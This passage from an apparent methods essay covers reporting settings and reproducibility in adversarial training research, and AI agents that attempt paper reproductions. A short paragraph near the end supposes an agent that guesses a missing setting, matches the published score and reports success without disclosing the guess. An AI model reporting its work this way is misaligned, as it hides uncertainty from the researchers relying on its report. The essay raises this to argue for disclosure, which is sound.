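A general checklist can't list every setting particular to one field, so the table below lists those for adversarial training, in four parts. The last column describes one of the better-documented recent runs, in which Pan and Yao trained a CIFAR-10 model with PGD and weight averaging.

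| Part | Setting | What it lets a reader check | Pan and Yao's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data and augmentation | Whether extra images explain a gain | CIFAR-10 only; 4-pixel padding, random crops and flips |
| Training | Network | Whether size explains a gain | ResNet-18 |
| Training | Loss and its weights | Whether two runs share an objective | Standard loss, label smoothing of 0.4 |
| Training | Optimizer and weight decay | Whether the baseline had the same advantages | SGD, momentum 0.9, weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
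| Training | Batch size and schedule | Whether the learning rate suits the batch size | 128; one-cycle, rate 0.1, peak unclear |
| Training | Epochs and weight updates | Whether two runs trained equally long | 100 epochs, or about 38,300 updates |
| Training | Weight averaging | Which copy of the weights the score describes | Decay rate of 0.9995 |
| Training attack | Norm, epsilon and pixel scale | Whether training matched the threat model | Not in the setup |
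| Training attack | Steps and step size | Whether the attack could cross the allowed region | Not in the setup |
| Training attack | Starting point and clipping | How large the training changes really were | Not in the setup |
| Training attack | Batch normalization mode | Which network the attack saw | Not in the setup |
| Checkpoint | Images used to choose | Whether test images influenced the choice | 1,000 held-out training images |
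| Checkpoint | Attack used to choose | Whether a weak attack picked the model | PGD-10, step size not in the setup |
| Checkpoint | Chosen epoch and last score | How far robust overfitting had gone | Not in the results table |
| Evaluation attack | Norm, epsilon and pixel scale | Whether two scores are comparable | Not in the setup |
| Evaluation attack | Attack, version and restarts | How tight the upper bound is | AutoAttack, version not in the setup |
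| Evaluation attack | Number of test images | How precise the score is | Not in the setup |
| Evaluation attack | Seeds and the score of each | Whether a lead is larger than chance | Seeds 0, 1 and 2; 50.49 ± 0.15%, no separate scores |

The description covers ordinary training settings well but gives almost no detail about the training attack, which is what makes the training adversarial. A reader can't work out the number of attack steps from the training times. PGD training took 6,954 seconds and plain single-step training took 1,996 seconds, which is consistent with either seven or ten PGD steps, depending on how much of each run was spent on other work such as validation.

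Pan and Yao have released their code and configuration files, so a reader who checks them can fill most of these gaps in minutes. But most readers will use the paper's tables to compare it with other papers, and they can't do that with an AutoAttack score reported without its epsilon.

### What each released item makes checkable

| Item | What a reader can check with it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
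| Weights | The reported score, under the original attack or a stronger one | How the team trained and chose the model |
| Code | Details missing from the paper, such as starting noise | Which options the reported run used |
| Configuration file | The exact values for one run | Whether the published score came from that run |
| Training logs | The schedule followed and the accuracy at each epoch | Whether another seed would behave the same way |
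| Per-seed results | The spread between runs and any failures | What caused the spread, and whether the team left out runs |

Released weights are the most useful material for checking a robustness claim, because readers can test them against stronger attacks developed after publication. Croce and Hein could measure lower accuracy than reported for dozens of models only because the networks were available to attack. Readers can learn little about training from weights alone, as the case of the missing ImageNet logs showed.

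Trained weights are also the largest item to release. NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to submit code for review, in a zip file of less than 100 megabytes. Pang and colleagues list 44.70 for ResNet-18 and 193.20 for WRN-34-10, labelled as millions of parameters. These figures seem to be file sizes in megabytes, because the usual CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million parameters, which take up 44.7 megabytes at four bytes each. If so, a ResNet-18 would fit in the zip file but a WRN-34-10 would not. Released code also lets a reader catch this kind of labelling error, since counting a network's parameters takes one line of code.

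Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 models but released weights for only some of them, mainly Wide ResNets, which take longest to train and were their most robust. This is a sensible way to save storage, because other teams can more easily retrain the small networks, but only if the code and settings for those networks are complete.

Configuration files and per-seed results take up only a few kilobytes, so size is no reason to withhold them. If the FastAT Benchmark reported the result for each of its three seeds instead of a mean and standard deviation, readers could check whether ELLE's 32.46% came from one failed seed.

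Users of released code also record what is missing. *ReproRepo* (2026) collects the GitHub issues people open when they can't reproduce a paper's results, and uses them to test whether AI systems can find the same problems. Reading a method's open issues is a quick first check for someone deciding whether to build on it.

### When released code stops running

Code can become unusable within a few years. In *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) tried to repeat results from a survey of certified robustness, a related field that tries to prove mathematically that no allowed change to the input can alter a prediction. The survey's team had released a toolkit, VeriGauge, with installation scripts and a list of software versions.

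Some of the listed software versions were no longer available. The toolkit needed TensorFlow 1, which doesn't work with Python 3.8 or later, so Moulton and colleagues installed Python 3.7 separately. The program still couldn't use their new graphics card, so they moved to an older computer with a GTX 1080, the same model used in the original study. The program then ran out of RAM. After they added 64 gigabytes of swap space on disk, it tried to use 18.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, but the card had only 8.

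The researchers ran 16 of the original tests and compared their results with the published ones for five versions of a network that classifies MNIST digits.

| Version | Published accuracy | Reproduced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.05% | 95.00% |
| Adv1 | 98.00% | 98.00% |
| Cadv1 | 96.89% | 96.00% |
| Adv3 | 83.27% | 78.00% |
| Cadv3 | 35.87% | 28.00% |

Sampling noise is a simpler explanation for these differences, some of which Moulton and colleagues call profound and blame on the original study's poor reproducibility. All five reproduced figures are whole percentages, which suggests that the run tested only 100 images. With 100 images, the standard error is about 3.7 points for Adv3 and 4.8 points for Cadv3, so the gaps of 5.27 and 7.87 points are each less than two standard errors. If Moulton and colleagues had reported the number of test images, one of the entries in the reporting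 table, readers could have checked whether the gaps were larger than sampling noise would produce.

The installation problems are much better evidence. Moulton and colleagues recommend containers, which package a program with the software versions it needs. A container would have resolved the Python and TensorFlow conflicts, but not a shortage of graphics card memory. They also warn that containers don't replace documentation. With a complete list of settings, someone can rebuild a run in a new library even after the original program has stopped working.

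### Reproduction by AI agents

AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task, writes and runs code and reads the results, can now attempt reproductions on a scale that few human teams could. In the *RECLAIM* test, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result from each of 100 papers and set a tolerance and a computing budget for reproducing it. They gave the agents the paper, everything its authors had released and the number to reproduce, but withheld the configuration that produced that number, which the agents had to work out.

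| What the authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

These rates probably understate what agents could do in late 2026, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. Each row also covers different papers, and authors who release everything may write clearer ones. The strongest agent overall dropped from a 41% success rate to 27% on papers without weights and 12% on papers without code, but only the drop to 12% is larger than chance would explain.

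A failed attempt doesn't prove a paper is incomplete. The agents' most common error, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of those misses came from the agent and how many from seeds or hardware, because no person reproduced the same results on their computers. Lack of computing time was rarely the problem, since failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average.

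Code that runs may still not reproduce a paper's reported results. *PaperDoctor* (2026) had agents try to check claims from ICML papers selected for special presentation. The agents ran 132 of 167 planned reproductions, but only 19 of those matched the reported number. Missing code or weights was the most common reason that plans could not start, accounting for 33.1% of such cases when papers from other fields are included.

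*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a 19-day event in 2026 in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266, about 12%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single attempt, successful or not, is weak evidence of whether a paper can be reproduced.

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of fuller reporting. They reorganized papers and their code into packages that list every setting with its reason and search range, the software versions, the hardware and the seeds. Agents using these packages succeeded at 64.4% of reproduction tasks, compared with 57.4% for agents using the ordinary paper and code. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from better organization rather than more information, since the team's software can build such packages from existing papers and repositories.

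Better agents may make incomplete papers harder to notice. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) trains an agent on 310 tasks, in each of which it must recreate a hidden figure from a paper, partly so that it learns to infer missing details. An agent that knows the field could fill in a missing weight decay with 5 × 10⁻⁴, get the published score and report success. Having agents list every value they had to guess would be more informative. Over many papers, these lists would give a count of missing settings like the one Liu and colleagues made, but limited to settings missing from both the paper and the released code.

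None of these tests focuses on adversarial training, but the field would suit one. The PGD run in the reporting table took about two hours, and Salunkhe and colleagues allowed up to 96 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, for their most demanding papers. An agent could therefore train such a model with several seeds and guesses for each missing setting, and show which guesses change the score.

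### Objections to fuller reporting

A long list of settings can make the few that matter hard to find. Liu and colleagues accept that people skim papers while AI agents benefit from exhaustive detail, and conclude that one document can't serve both. In their tests on open-ended research tasks, records of earlier failures sped up the agents' work but could also keep a capable agent from trying something new.

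The main text can give the threat model, the checkpoint rule, the evaluation attack and every difference between the new method's recipe and the baseline's, and a configuration file can hold the rest. Authors can also save space by citing a published recipe, provided it is complete. "We follow Pang and colleagues", for example, does not specify the batch normalization mode.

The other objection is that released code makes a written description redundant. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) comes close to this view, arguing that code already serves as the source of truth and that authors should link their text explicitly to it instead of trying to write down every detail. In its experiments, agents reproduced social-science results from the text and data alone, and many of their errors came from details the papers omitted.

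This is right for exact values, because a person copying thirty settings into a table will make mistakes that a program wouldn't. But the code has to keep running, or at least stay readable, and it has to show which options produced the published result. Even with code, data and weights, the best agent in *RECLAIM* failed on most papers.

Code also can't show what its authors meant it to do. If a program applies a limit of 8/255 to standardized pixels, a reader can recognize the mistake only by knowing that the authors meant the limit for the original image. Salunkhe and colleagues found seven papers that gave a different setting from their released model description or configuration file. Readers could find these conflicts only by comparing the sources. Authors could generate the table of settings from the configuration file to prevent copying errors, and write the threat model by hand so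 that readers can compare it with the code.
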